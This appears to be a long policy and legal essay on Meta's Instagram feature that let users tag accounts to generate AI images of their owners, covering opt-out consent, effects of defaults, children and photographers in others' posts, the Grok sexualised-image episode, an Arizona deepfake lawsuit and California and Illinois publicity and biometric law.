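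Requiring consent goes too far when the subject is a politician. The documented consent that CAA demanded would let ministers veto cartoons of themselves, and political satire depends on not having to ask. The reuse setting already gave politicians too much control, because those who turned it off, as the Australian MP Allegra Spender did, also stopped satirists from using the tagging feature on them. The loss to satire was small, since satirists could still use a screenshot. Realistic fakes raise a separate problem because viewers may mistake them for real photos and miss the joke. Politicians can fairly object to that without having a right to approve the jokes.

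Meta's case is weakest for a private person with a public account and 80 followers. Such a person may think of the account as a place for friends, but strangers can see it too. The security engineer Alec Muffett discusses a woman with 267 followers whose post of her child drew nearly 7,000 views, 90% of them from people who did not follow her. Muffett thought her wishes fair but found it odd that she had shared the photo with the world and not just with friends. Someone with 80 followers could be surprised in the same way, but would have little ground for complaint if strangers only looked at the posts.

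Tagging let strangers do much more than look at this person's photos. It made a bigger difference for this person than for any of the others, because few strangers would otherwise have bothered to save the photos. This person also has no agent to watch for misuse and no public role that invites satire. Posting to 80 people doesn't suggest that the person wants to appear in a stranger's pictures.

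## Opting out, being told and taking consent back

Anyone with 80 followers who disliked tagging could have turned it off. Meta's claim that everyone else consented depends on how good that chance to refuse was. In everyday life, people who consent do or say something to show it, know what they are agreeing to, and can usually change their minds. Legal tests of consent differ in detail, but the tagging feature did not clearly meet any of these three everyday conditions.

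### The two switches

The reuse setting had two switches, one for reels, Instagram's short videos, and one for posts, which also covered the profile photo. To opt out, a user opened their profile, tapped the menu, chose "Settings and activity", scrolled to "Sharing and reuse" and turned off both switches, which took about six taps. Yona pointed out that the desktop version of Instagram did not show the setting, so users had to do this in the phone app.

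Even people who found the switches could set them incorrectly. Proton (2026), a company that sells encrypted email, warned that the on and off positions looked nearly identical, and told readers that the button sat on the right when a switch was off. Yona told readers to slide it to the left to turn it off, as phone switches normally work. If Yona was right, anyone who relied on Proton's description could have left reuse on while believing they had refused.

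Kanchwala also reported complaints in *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool* that the switches turned themselves back on. One user posted a screen recording and said that only making the account private had stopped it. A few complaints don't show how common the fault was, and it may have been a bug in an unfinished rollout.

A bigger problem is that there were separate switches for posts and reels, but not for AI pictures and older features such as remixes, in which one user builds a new reel around somebody else's material. A dancer who welcomed remixes because they brought in new followers could not keep them and refuse AI pictures made from the same reels. So even when a user had read the label carefully and left the switch on, Meta could not tell whether they were agreeing to AI pictures or just wanted to keep remixes.

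*Instagram re-use feature*, a guide from the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, describes how to turn off reuse for a single photo or reel by opening the post, tapping the three dots, choosing "Turn off reuse" and confirming. This suited people who wanted to protect only a few pictures, such as those showing their children, because protecting 200 photos this way would have taken about 800 taps.

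Adults could not limit reuse to friends, although Instagram had already built that option for teenagers. According to Dubawa, under-18s with public accounts could allow reuse by everyone, by people they followed (the default) or by nobody. Meta excluded these teenagers from tagging altogether. The same three choices would have suited adults well, since Meta's own examples of tagging involved friends and collaborators.

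### The demand for opt-in and Meta's reply

The talent agency CAA objected the day after the launch. Ray (2026), in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, quotes the agency as saying that innovation should give creators "real control, not handing it over to platforms". Tubefilter reported another part of the statement, in which CAA called on Meta to "make protection the default" and let people opt in if they wanted others to use their likeness. CAA also demanded documented consent, which goes further than turning the setting off by default because somebody would have to keep a record of who had agreed to what.

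The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members how to opt out but objected to their having to do so. "The burden should not be on individuals to opt out," the union said in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *SAG-AFTRA urges members to opt out as Meta faces backlash* (2026). eWeek reported that the union wanted a "clear and conspicuous OPT-IN".

That phrase echoes the union's contract with producers. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* explains that a producer who wants to scan an actor must give notice ahead of time and get consent that is "clear and conspicuous", not buried in the fine print. The union was in effect asking Meta to treat Instagram's users much as producers already had to treat its members. The same document acknowledges that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned, so an actor can consent explicitly without being very free to refuse. If tagging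 had had its own switch, Instagram's users would have been freer to refuse, because they would have lost little by turning it off.

*Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, called for a change of policy at Meta and for Congress to require any company to get affirmative consent before using a person's image or likeness for AI products.

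Meta replied that adults with public accounts could "opt out with just a couple clicks", which is accurate if the count starts at the last menu. This reply addressed the effort involved, but critics mainly objected that people had to act at all. Someone who has never heard of the tagging feature has no reason to open the menu.

Meta had also handled consent differently in its own earlier features. When Instagram introduced photo remixes in 2022, it turned them on for new photos but left them off for photos people had already posted, though users could allow them one post at a time, according to The Verge Today's *Instagram reels public photo remixing*. When Facebook began offering AI collages of the pictures on people's phones, it asked for their permission first, as MacRumors' *Facebook's New Collage Feature May Use Your Images for AI Training* (2025) reported. Meta may have asked because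 the phone pictures were private. But the collages were also private unless the user shared them, while anyone could use Muse Image to make and download a picture of a stranger they tagged.

PPC Land cites research by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, which found that eight of ten social apps enrolled users by default. Although the research concerned AI training, it suggests that Meta's opt-out approach was common in the industry, which does not mean that users had agreed to it.

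### How much a default decides

Researchers have measured how much defaults affect people's choices. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked members of an online panel who had just answered a health survey whether they wanted to hear about more such surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, while about 96% allowed contact when they had to tick a box to refuse.

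The two boxes differed in wording as well as in default, since one offered to notify people and the other offered not to. The researchers therefore varied the wording and the default separately in a second experiment. Each had its own effect, and the two effects added together.

Everyone in these experiments was shown the question, but most Instagram users were not, so the default probably mattered more on Instagram than in the experiments. On the other hand, people who learn that strangers can make pictures of them have a stronger reason to act than people who might get more email about health surveys. The posts that spread in July show that some did act.

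Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. This means that if 100 people who had to opt in were ranked from least to most inclined to choose an option, a typical person who had to opt out would rank about 75th. Results varied a lot between studies; several found no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones. Meta's default therefore very likely enlarged the pool of accounts, but the average effect can't show by how much.

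In 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, commissioned a survey of about 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training. This is limited evidence of what users wanted from tagging. The group was campaigning against Meta's training plans at the time, German users may be more cautious than others, and people can dislike an idea in a survey without minding enough to change a setting. Training is also a different use from tagging, which might have been more popular because some people found it fun, or less popular because it singled people out.

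### One million accounts

Meta has not published how many people turned the reuse setting off, so this example uses invented numbers. It assumes that there are one million eligible accounts and that only 5% of their holders ever change the setting, whether it starts on or off. It also assumes that 7% of holders would like others to be able to tag them, a figure borrowed from the noyb survey, and that people who change the setting do so to match their wishes.

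| | Reuse on by default | Reuse off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that others can tag | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| People included without wanting it | 880,000 | 0 |
| People left out who wanted to join | 0 | 20,000 |

The opt-out default makes the pool 19 times larger, although the people and their wishes are the same. A company that cited the 950,000 available accounts as a sign of support would mostly be counting people who had done nothing.

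The second and third rows depend on the 7%. If 60% of people wanted to be available for tagging, opt-in would leave out 550,000 who wanted to join, while opt-out would include 350,000 who did not. With these assumptions, opt-out produces fewer errors whenever more than half of people are in favour. This is an argument for opt-out when a feature is popular, and Meta could have tried to make it by surveying a sample of users before launch.

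It would still have had to compare the harm of wrongly leaving people out with the harm of wrongly including them. Someone wrongly left out misses a joke picture until they find the switch. But a person who is wrongly included may find their face in a picture that embarrasses them at work, and using the switch afterwards doesn't remove that picture. Preventing one wrongful inclusion justifies quite a few wrongful exclusions, so a narrow majority in favour would not have been enough.

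The fixed 5% is the least realistic assumption. A company can advertise a feature it wants people to join, but it has little reason to publicise how to opt out of a default that benefits it. In July, critics and journalists publicised how to opt out of Meta's feature.

### What people were told

Meta could have told account holders that the setting existed and that somebody had used their photos. It mentioned the setting in its launch post, which few Instagram users are likely to read. News reports describe no message from Meta to the people it enrolled. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* describes how a reporter found the setting already on for an account in France, where nobody had reported that the tagging feature was available.

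On the use of photos, Instagram told users on its help page, "You will not be notified about content created using AI features at Meta." Android Authority called this "an odd limitation". It was odd because Instagram did notify people about remixes and stickers, as Dubawa noted. Meta evidently thought people would want to know about a remix, which usually keeps the original recognisable, but it gave no reason for not telling them about an invented scene with their face in it.

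A default setting can go unnoticed for days. In late June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in an AI tool that alters pictures. According to PPC Land, the tool had visibly deformed a bicycle in one of REI's adverts, which ran on Instagram for about a week before the marketing team noticed. REI had staff whose job included looking at its adverts, and the faulty picture was public. The tagging feature lasted less than half as long as that advert ran, and an ordinary person whose colleague had made a picture and sent it to three friends would have had far less chance of finding out.

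Public Citizen listed the missing notifications among its objections, and CAA wanted artists to be able to monitor how people used their likeness. Meta's public replies addressed neither point. The company did say that people could report an objectionable AI picture by pressing and holding it and choosing the thumbs-down, as Kanchwala explained. This requires having the picture on screen, so it doesn't help the person pictured if only the maker and the maker's friends have seen it.

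Notifying people after someone used their photos to make an image would have let them object, ask the maker to delete it, and decide whether to leave reuse on. It would not have been consent, because the image would already exist. People who never learn that someone has used their photos also cannot judge from experience whether the default suits them.

### Opting out on the second day

Suppose Dana, a teacher with a public account, first hears about tagging on the evening of Wednesday 8 July. A former pupil tagged the account that morning and made a picture of Dana asleep at a desk in front of a class, which Dana doesn't know exists.

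Instagram users who wanted to turn off reuse may not have had the switches right away. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* advised readers who could not find them to check again in a day or two, but two days was most of the time the feature existed. Reports do not establish whether others could tag an account before its switches appeared. If they could, the account's owner could refuse during that time only by making the account private.

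Luckily, Dana finds both switches. From then on, if the setting works properly, nobody else can tag the account. But the pupil's picture stays where it is. Instagram's help page was clear about this too. The rule for AI pictures was stricter than the one for remixes, as Dubawa's guide shows.

| What the account holder does | Remixes and similar posts | AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off reuse | Existing ones stay | Existing ones stay |
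| Deletes the original photo or reel | Instagram removes them | Existing ones stay |
| Makes the account private | Instagram removes them, but restores them if the account is public again within 24 hours | Existing ones stay |

To remove remixes in this way, Instagram must keep a link between each remix and the post it came from. Meta could have kept a similar link for AI pictures, because Meta AI had to look up the tagged account to fetch its photos. When the account holder withdrew permission, Meta could then have deleted the picture from the maker's conversation with Meta AI and from any Instagram post that contained it.

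There are fair objections to doing this automatically. A remix exists only on Instagram, but people could download an AI picture and send it anywhere, and Meta can't delete files from their phones. One picture may also combine photos from several accounts, so one person's refusal would delete something the others liked. And a picture that a friend made with Dana's permission would disappear along with the pupil's. These objections don't rule out a button for requesting deletion. With one, Dana could have chosen which pictures to remove from Meta's services, if Meta had disclosed which pictures existed.

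Meta withdraws the feature on Friday 10 July. Nothing changes for Dana, because reuse is already off and the picture already exists. Meta did not say in its update what would happen to such pictures, and gave people no way to ask whether somebody had tagged them.

The pictures most likely stayed with the people who made them. Instagram had promised this on its help page, and Meta announced no change. Meta may have deleted its own copies without saying so, but there is no public evidence either way. Even after it stopped the feature, Meta could presumably have told account holders what had happened, since this would require only a record of the usernames people had typed. Dana might then have learned about the picture from Meta rather than from a parent at the school.

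### Services that asked first

Since 2024, Meta had asked people's permission to make AI pictures of them, under terms set out in its *AI Disclosures* (2024). Users who wanted these pictures supplied photos for that purpose. For each new picture, the software turned the photos into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the person looks, and deleted the embedding within seconds. Users could withdraw consent by deleting their photos.

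Users of the 2024 tool also had to promise that the photos showed nobody but themselves. Two years later, the tagging feature made pictures of people from photos that somebody else had chosen to fetch, which often showed other people too. Asking first also benefited Meta, because people who used the 2024 tool gave up any claims against the company under the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas. Someone tagged by a stranger had not agreed to any such waiver for that purpose.

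The Meta AI app now has a similar arrangement. According to Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*, the chatbot makes pictures of users only when they ask, and turning the function off deletes their setup photos. Meta therefore already had a working process in which people took the photos knowing what they were for, agreed to their use and could delete them later.

An opt-in can be too broad, just as a default can, if permission for one thing is treated as permission for another. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* described an earlier test in which a person who had used Meta AI to edit a selfie later found an AI slideshow of themselves in their feed, standing in "an endless maze of mirrors". The pictures went only to the person in them, so the harm was small.

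OpenAI's video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, is the nearest comparison to tagging because it also let people put one another into invented scenes. To take part, a person recorded a short video of themselves and chose who could use their likeness, from only themselves to everyone. OpenAI wrote in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that people could withdraw this permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that contained their likeness, including drafts other people had not posted.

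OpenAI at first treated copyrighted characters differently. Film studios and other rights holders had to opt out if they did not want users to make videos of their characters. Within a week, videos of well-known cartoon characters had spread, and on 3 October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give rights holders finer control, closer to the opt-in model for likeness.

The consent rule on likeness had gaps as well. The actor Bryan Cranston's likeness appeared in Sora videos without permission, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. The rule also didn't protect the dead. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

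OpenAI shut Sora down months after promising the new controls, as eWeek noted. There is therefore no long record of how well its consent system worked. The closure does not show that an app which asks people first cannot survive, because services close for many reasons, including the cost of running them, and most complaints about Sora were about people and characters whose permission OpenAI had not obtained.

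### The case against asking first

The best reason for Meta's default is that a tool for putting friends in a picture, unlike a filter for one's own photos, is useless if the friends aren't available. Suppose someone wants to make a party invitation with four friends in it. Using the invented figures from before, if 95% of accounts are available, all four friends will be available in about 81% of cases. If 5% are available, the chance is one in 160,000. Friends tend to join things together, so the real chance would be better than one in 160,000, but a new feature could easily fail before enough people had found the switch.

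This argument depends on people having to find the switch in advance. Meta could instead have asked for permission when someone was tagged. The friend would get a message saying that somebody wanted to use their photos for an invitation, and could agree once, agree to all requests from that person, or refuse. Instagram already lets people approve tags in ordinary posts before they appear on their profiles. A request would delay the picture by minutes or hours, which is tolerable for a birthday invitation. Many tagged strangers would not answer, but Meta had not advertised the feature as a way of using strangers' photos.

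People who get too many requests and notifications stop reading them, and a popular singer might get thousands a day. Many internet users already accept cookie notices without looking. A flood of requests could similarly produce a lot of agreement that meant very little, because people who tap "allow" automatically hardly know what they agreed to.

It would probably be better to send fewer requests and save them for the uses people are most likely to mind. Anyone could give their close friends standing permission. Famous people could refuse all requests or let an agent handle them. For everything else, a weekly summary would be enough, or a page listing the pictures others had made of them, like the one Sora had. Most people would rarely look at such a page, but Dana could have checked it on Wednesday evening.

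## The account holder and the people in the photos

Turning off reuse protected Dana's own account, but not a staff photo on the school's public account or a friend's wedding pictures with Dana in them. The setting applied to an account, and only the account holder could change it. Meta gave no separate control over reuse to the people pictured or to the photographer, who often owns the copyright.

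### One photo from a birthday dinner

Suppose Leila posts a photo of her birthday dinner on her public account. It shows her with two friends, Tom and Priya, and her six-year-old nephew, Sam. Marco, another guest and a professional photographer, took the picture.

| Person | What they want | What the reuse setting let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | Friends may make AI pictures from the photo, but strangers may not | Allow everyone or nobody |
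| Tom, who has his own account | No AI pictures of him | Refuse for his account, but not for Leila's |
| Priya, who isn't on Instagram | No AI pictures of her | Nothing |
| Sam | His parents want him left out | Nothing |
| Marco | Leila may post the photo, but nobody may rework it | Nothing |

The others could ask Leila to turn off reuse for that post, and she would probably agree. But they would first have to know about the feature and the post. They would also have to ask every other guest who posted pictures of the evening.

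Leila had no authority to agree on Priya's behalf to a stranger's invented scene, though Priya probably expected her to show the picture to people. A defender of Meta could reply that people post group photos all the time without asking everybody in them, which is a fair point about posting but doesn't extend to invented scenes.

How much this mattered depends on how Meta's software chose a face from an account's photos, which Meta never explained. If it always chose the account holder, the other guests were fairly safe. But eWeek wrote that a user could place "a person from its posts" in a new scene, which could mean Tom, and Proton warned that the pictures could include other people from an account's photos. Neither described testing this. According to *Meta Just Made Your Public Instagram Photos Fair Game for AI*, an article on the photography site Fstoppers, users could also alter another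 person's photos. Anyone who altered the whole dinner photo might have kept all four faces in it.

### Children in adults' posts

Meta excluded the accounts of under-18s from tagging. Instagram does not allow children under 13 to have their own accounts, so this exclusion mainly protected teenagers. Younger children like Sam appear mostly in photos that adults post.

eWeek noted in July that Meta had not explained how Muse Image would handle a child in an adult's public post, and Open Magazine's *Meta's New AI Tool Can Generate Your Face Without Asking* reported the same gap. Meta may have had software that recognised children's faces and refused to use them, but it didn't mention any. Its content rules would have forbidden a sexual picture of Sam, but not a picture of him as a pirate.

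Meta does not appear to have answered the question since. It did not mention children in its 10 July update, and it had little reason to return to the subject after withdrawing the tagging feature.

An earlier dispute suggests what the answer might have been. In 2025 Meta promoted Threads, its text-based social app, with parents' photos of 13-year-old schoolgirls, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Accused of Using Photos of 13-Year-Old Schoolgirls to Promote Threads* (2025). A spokesperson defended the images as "back-to-school photos posted publicly by parents". Meta had systems to avoid recommending teenagers' posts, but they went by the age of the account holder, and adults had posted these photos. If Meta applied the same rule to tagging, Leila's photo of Sam was available because Leila is an adult.

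Meta could probably have protected some of these children. PetaPixel's *Instagram Adds Safety Features to Accounts That Feature Photos of Children* (2025) reported that the company was moving adult-run accounts that mainly show children to stricter message settings, so it had some way of identifying those accounts and could have excluded them from tagging too. This would not have helped Sam, who appears in one of Leila's hundreds of photos.

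Parents normally make decisions for their children, so a mother who reads about tagging and leaves reuse on arguably has the authority to make that choice for her child. But because reuse was on by default, Meta could not tell whether she had made a choice at all. Many of the adults who post pictures of children are also not the children's parents. Leila is Sam's aunt, and schools and football clubs post children's photos too.

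A related complaint arose two months after tagging ended. *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children from Social Media* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, concerns Kalie Robins, an American content creator who posted a video of her daughter on Instagram. Meta AI then reportedly suggested questions that revealed personal details about her children, including details from deleted photos. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence about what happened. If the summary is accurate, removing tagging did not stop Meta AI from drawing on a parent's posts about a child.

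### Copying a face, a photograph or a style

CAA's demand for consent, as quoted by Axios, covered anyone's "name, image, likeness, voice, or creative work". This treats a person's face and a photographer's work the same way, although people object to copying them for different reasons.

If a stranger tags Marco's professional account and gets a picture of one of his clients, the client has more reason to object than Marco does, because the picture shows the client's face. Marco can object too, since his clients let him show their portraits to attract business and may blame him if strangers start making pictures of them. Fstoppers raised this worry about portrait subjects, and about children and others who happen to be in a photographer's photos.

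A photographer can object to a copy of his picture even when the people in it have been replaced. Suppose Marco has photographed a bride on a cliff at sunset, and a user asks for the same picture with another woman in her place. The new picture has Marco's composition and light, and he can object that he made the original, even if the bride was the one who posted it. Meta tells users to post only content that doesn't violate other people's intellectual property rights, which makes the bride responsible for having Marco's permission. But if Marco allowed her only to post the photo, she couldn't give Meta permission to let others rework it, whatever her reuse setting.

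A user might instead ask for a picture of a dog in Marco's style. The picture would show none of his clients, and no single photo of his might be recognisable in it. Digital Camera World found that Muse Image could imitate a style this way. Of the objections about consent, the objection to imitating style is the weakest, because photographers have always learned by imitating one another, and copyright generally protects particular photographs, not a way of taking them. Turning off reuse would not have protected the style either, since users could still describe it in words.

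Marco's better argument is about money. He may have spent 15 years developing a look that people who might have hired him can now get from a free tool by typing his username. That is a reason to pay photographers, or to stop people from using a working photographer's name as a command, but not to give anyone a veto over pictures that resemble theirs. Making his account private to avoid the tool would also have lost Marco business. Capture, an Australian photography magazine, recommended private accounts as the surest protection from Meta's AI, but Pixsy pointed out that for most working photographers a private account defeats the point of being on Instagram.

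It is also unclear whether opting out protected work photographers had already posted. Fstoppers quoted Meta's support page as saying changes to the setting "only apply to future media", and concluded that years of existing photos stayed open to reuse. eWeek and Proton understood the setting to block any new AI picture made from the account. "Future media" could mean future posts or future AI pictures. Digital Camera World's blocked account fits the reading by eWeek and Proton but doesn't settle the question, because reuse was off before the test.

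### The misuse people feared

Critics in July also worried about malicious users. One person on X called the feature a "privacy landmine waiting to detonate", and Proton linked that remark to the harm AI image tools had done on other platforms. The obvious fear was of sexual pictures, which a blackmailer could also threaten to send to someone's family. A scammer could use a convincing picture to pose as the person in it, and Pixsy was still warning about this in October.

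These fears had a recent precedent in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. From late December 2025, many users asked it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The increase came after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

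Conger and colleagues at The New York Times conservatively estimated that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of the full set through two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether the images were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a study of more than 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Women in minimal clothing therefore made up roughly 43% of the total, close to the newspaper's figure.

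The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, reached a higher figure, partly because it also counted men and children. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Applied to the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, that share gives about three million, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

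The centre's definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear. The centre also did not examine the original photos or prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may show invented people, or users who wanted a picture of themselves in a bikini. Even if only a small fraction show real people whose photos were altered against their will, that would be a very large number of people.

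The Grok case shows how quickly this kind of abuse can grow when a large platform makes it easy and does little to stop it. It is weaker evidence about tagging, because Meta prohibited sexual pictures of real people and had filters meant to block them, while X did not bar users from having Grok put real people in bikinis until mid-January. But Grok's pictures were public, so victims could find them and researchers could count them, whereas Meta AI gave its pictures privately to the user who asked.

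### The women who sued in Arizona

In January 2026 three women sued several men and companies in an Arizona state court, alleging that the defendants used the women's Instagram photos to make AI pornography. One of the women, MG, waited tables at weekends and had just over 9,000 followers. She says in Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) that she used Instagram to share her life with the people closest to her. She found out about the AI material in the summer of 2025, when a follower sent her a link to videos of a scantily dressed woman with MG's face and tattoos in the same places as hers.

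According to the women's *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, the men took women's photos from social media, mostly Instagram, and used AI to make copies of the women that viewers could not tell from the real ones. They allegedly advertised these copies on Instagram and TikTok and sold nude pictures of them on subscription sites. They also allegedly sold instructions for doing the same, from $24.95 a month, along with access to an image generator called CreatorCore. By August 2025, according to the complaint, CreatorCore had more than 8,000 subscribers, who had made over 500,000 images and videos from the photos of more than 20,000 women and girls.

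Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) reports that the defendants had not responded to these allegations by March. Meta is not a defendant. The women also say that they asked Instagram to remove the posts and accounts using their likenesses, and that in November 2025 it suspended one account but restored it within hours, with the posts still up. If so, reporting pictures to Instagram did not reliably get them removed, even when the women knew where the pictures were.

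The alleged scheme began years before Muse Image and did not need a tagging feature. The men are accused of collecting the photos themselves and choosing AI models that had no safeguards against nudity. Tagging would have made it easier to put a woman's face into a picture, but Meta's filters were supposed to stop anyone from undressing her. Someone could have used tagging to make a clothed picture and another tool to remove the clothes, but a saved Instagram photo would have worked just as well as the tagged picture.

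Children's photos have been misused in similar ways. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, had found 332 adverts on Meta's platforms that contained AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Some used photos of real children, including images from a preteen girl's popular Instagram profile. Most of the adverts promoted AI apps made in China, not Meta's own tools.

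### Whether tagging itself caused such harm

No reporting on the tagging feature between July and October describes anyone using it to make a sexual picture, attempt extortion or run a scam. The Identity Theft Resource Center described only CNET's pirate picture when it discussed the feature a week after the withdrawal. The OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns*, another entry with AI-written text, classed the feature as a violation of rights and noted no physical harm.

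There may have been little abuse, since the feature lasted three days and Meta's filters presumably blocked many of the worst requests. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of that, because Meta didn't notify the people pictured and the pictures had no visible mark linking them to Meta AI. MG learned about the videos of her only because they were public and a follower recognised her.

People demonstrably appeared in invented pictures without their knowledge. The dispute over consent was partly about whether that was a harm in itself or only a risk of harm.

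### Would opt-in have solved the problem?

Requiring account holders to opt in would have solved much of the problem for them. It would also have made fewer photos of other people available, because fewer accounts would have taken part.

But suppose Leila had opted in because she liked the idea of friends making silly pictures of her. Her dinner photo would then have been available to strangers, with Tom, Priya and Sam still in it, and Marco would have had no more say than before. All of them would have depended on a choice Leila made about herself.

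The person who holds an account also may not be the person in its photos. Someone could open an account in Priya's name, upload pictures of her, opt in and then tag the account. Meta's records would show that the account holder had agreed, although Priya had not.

CAA's demand avoids this problem because it requires consent from the person whose likeness is used, rather than from the account holder. Meta's separate likeness tool comes closer to meeting that demand. Leila photographs herself for the tool, and a friend can then put her in an invitation without Meta AI taking anything from the dinner photo. The invitation would not use Tom's, Priya's or Sam's likeness, or Marco's work.

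Even this would not have prevented what the Arizona women describe. Their lawyer Cristina Perez told Axios that private accounts aren't safe either, because sometimes one of a woman's own connections takes the photos and uploads them to an AI service. Muse Image still accepts uploads. To require consent from everyone in an uploaded photo, Meta would have to scan each face and compare it with the faces of people who had agreed, which means processing the faces of people who never signed up. Meta also advertises that Muse Image can restore old family photos, but it would have to refuse many of them because some of the relatives in them are dead and can't consent.

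## What the law says about using a person's image this way

No court has published a ruling on the tagging feature, and legislatures passed most of the relevant statutes before anyone could make a realistic photo by typing a username. This section therefore includes both settled law and prediction.

One hypothetical case can be tested against each of these laws. Elena, a nurse, has a public Instagram account and has never opened the reuse setting. On 8 July a stranger called Greg tags her in Muse Image and gets a realistic picture of her in uniform, smoking outside a hospital. She might have a claim against Greg, who asked for the picture, or against Meta, which fetched her photos and made it. Whether she does depends largely on where she lives and what Greg does with the picture.

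### If Elena lives in California

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name or likeness. In the United States, it comes mostly from state law. Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, Elena could sue even if she weren't famous. She would have to prove that somebody knowingly used her likeness in a product, or to advertise or sell something, without her prior consent, and that this injured her. If she won, she would get the greater of $750 or her actual losses, plus any profits from the use.

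Greg is probably safe under this statute if he only sends the picture to friends, because he is selling nothing, but not if he puts it in an advert for nicotine patches. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a suit of that type. A content creator who had agreed to promote an underwear brand sued the company, alleging that it made and posted an AI video of her partly nude.

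A claim against Meta is harder, partly because Meta never put Elena in an advert. She could argue that the picture itself was the product and that her face was in it. Meta could answer that its product was the software, which it gave away, and that Greg chose the subject. She would also need to show more than that Meta makes money from its apps. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a California appeals court rejected a rapper's argument that Facebook had used his identity by showing adverts beside pages about him.

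The best precedent for Elena is *Fraley v. Facebook*. In 2011 Facebook introduced Sponsored Stories, which turned a user's "like" of a brand into an advert shown to that user's friends, with the user's name and profile picture. Several users sued under section 3344. Facebook argued that the users had consented by agreeing to its terms, that their likes were newsworthy, and that they had lost nothing.

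In December 2011 Judge Lucy Koh let most of the case go ahead. The plaintiffs had cited statements by Facebook executives that a friend's recommendation was worth more than an ordinary advert, and Koh accepted this as a plausible account of their loss. She could not settle at that stage whether the terms amounted to consent, because that was a question of fact. She also refused to apply section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, because the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook had created the adverts itself.

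Elena could use the points about consent and section 230, because her consent would rest on a switch she never saw and Meta's own model generated the picture. But *Fraley* was about adverts, and she would struggle with that element. Its plaintiffs also had no way to opt out of Sponsored Stories altogether, whereas she had a switch. Facebook settled the case for $20 million in 2013, paying about $15 to each person who filed a claim. Because the case never reached a verdict, Koh's decision shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

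Meta could also invoke free speech. California courts protect a picture of a real person if the artist has transformed the likeness into something new, but not if it is a literal copy. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), an appeals court gave no protection to a video game's exact digital copies of a rock band, which players could use to perform songs the band had never chosen. Muse Image was also meant to produce an exact likeness. But Elena's case may be different because she is not famous for smoking, while the game showed the musicians doing what they were famous for.

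Ordinary people have seldom brought these cases. A suit in Tennessee against Quantum Communications Development, a company based in the British Virgin Islands, may help show how they fare. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a Reuters columnist wrote in May 2026 that the suit raises a question courts increasingly face, whether publicity laws once associated with celebrities also protect private individuals. The firm quotes a lawyer who argues, as a prediction about where the law is going, that social media has blurred the difference between the two groups because many more people now have a likeness with commercial value.

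### Other claims against the person who made the picture

If Greg sends the picture to Elena's employer as though it were real, defamation fits better than the right of publicity. She would have to prove that the picture conveyed something false about her to another person, that Greg was at least careless about whether it was true, and usually that it damaged her reputation. A realistic picture of a nurse smoking in uniform could do that, but CNET's pirate picture couldn't, because nobody would take it as fact.

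Meta would again cite section 230. Courts have not settled how far that law covers pictures generated by a company's own model, and companies have reasons to avoid a ruling. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over false statements that Meta AI had generated about him, Meta settled within months.

A copyright claim may also be possible, but the copyright normally belongs to the photographer, as Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains. If Elena's sister took the photos, the sister would have to bring the claim and would first have to address Instagram's licence.

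### If Elena lives in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) has cost Meta more in private lawsuits than any other American privacy law. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry". Before a company collects any of these, it must give written notice of the purpose and duration and obtain a written release (Loevy & Loevy, *Complaint*, 2026, filed in a separate suit about voices). Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Since a 2019 Illinois Supreme Court ruling, people have been able to sue without proving that the violation caused them further harm.

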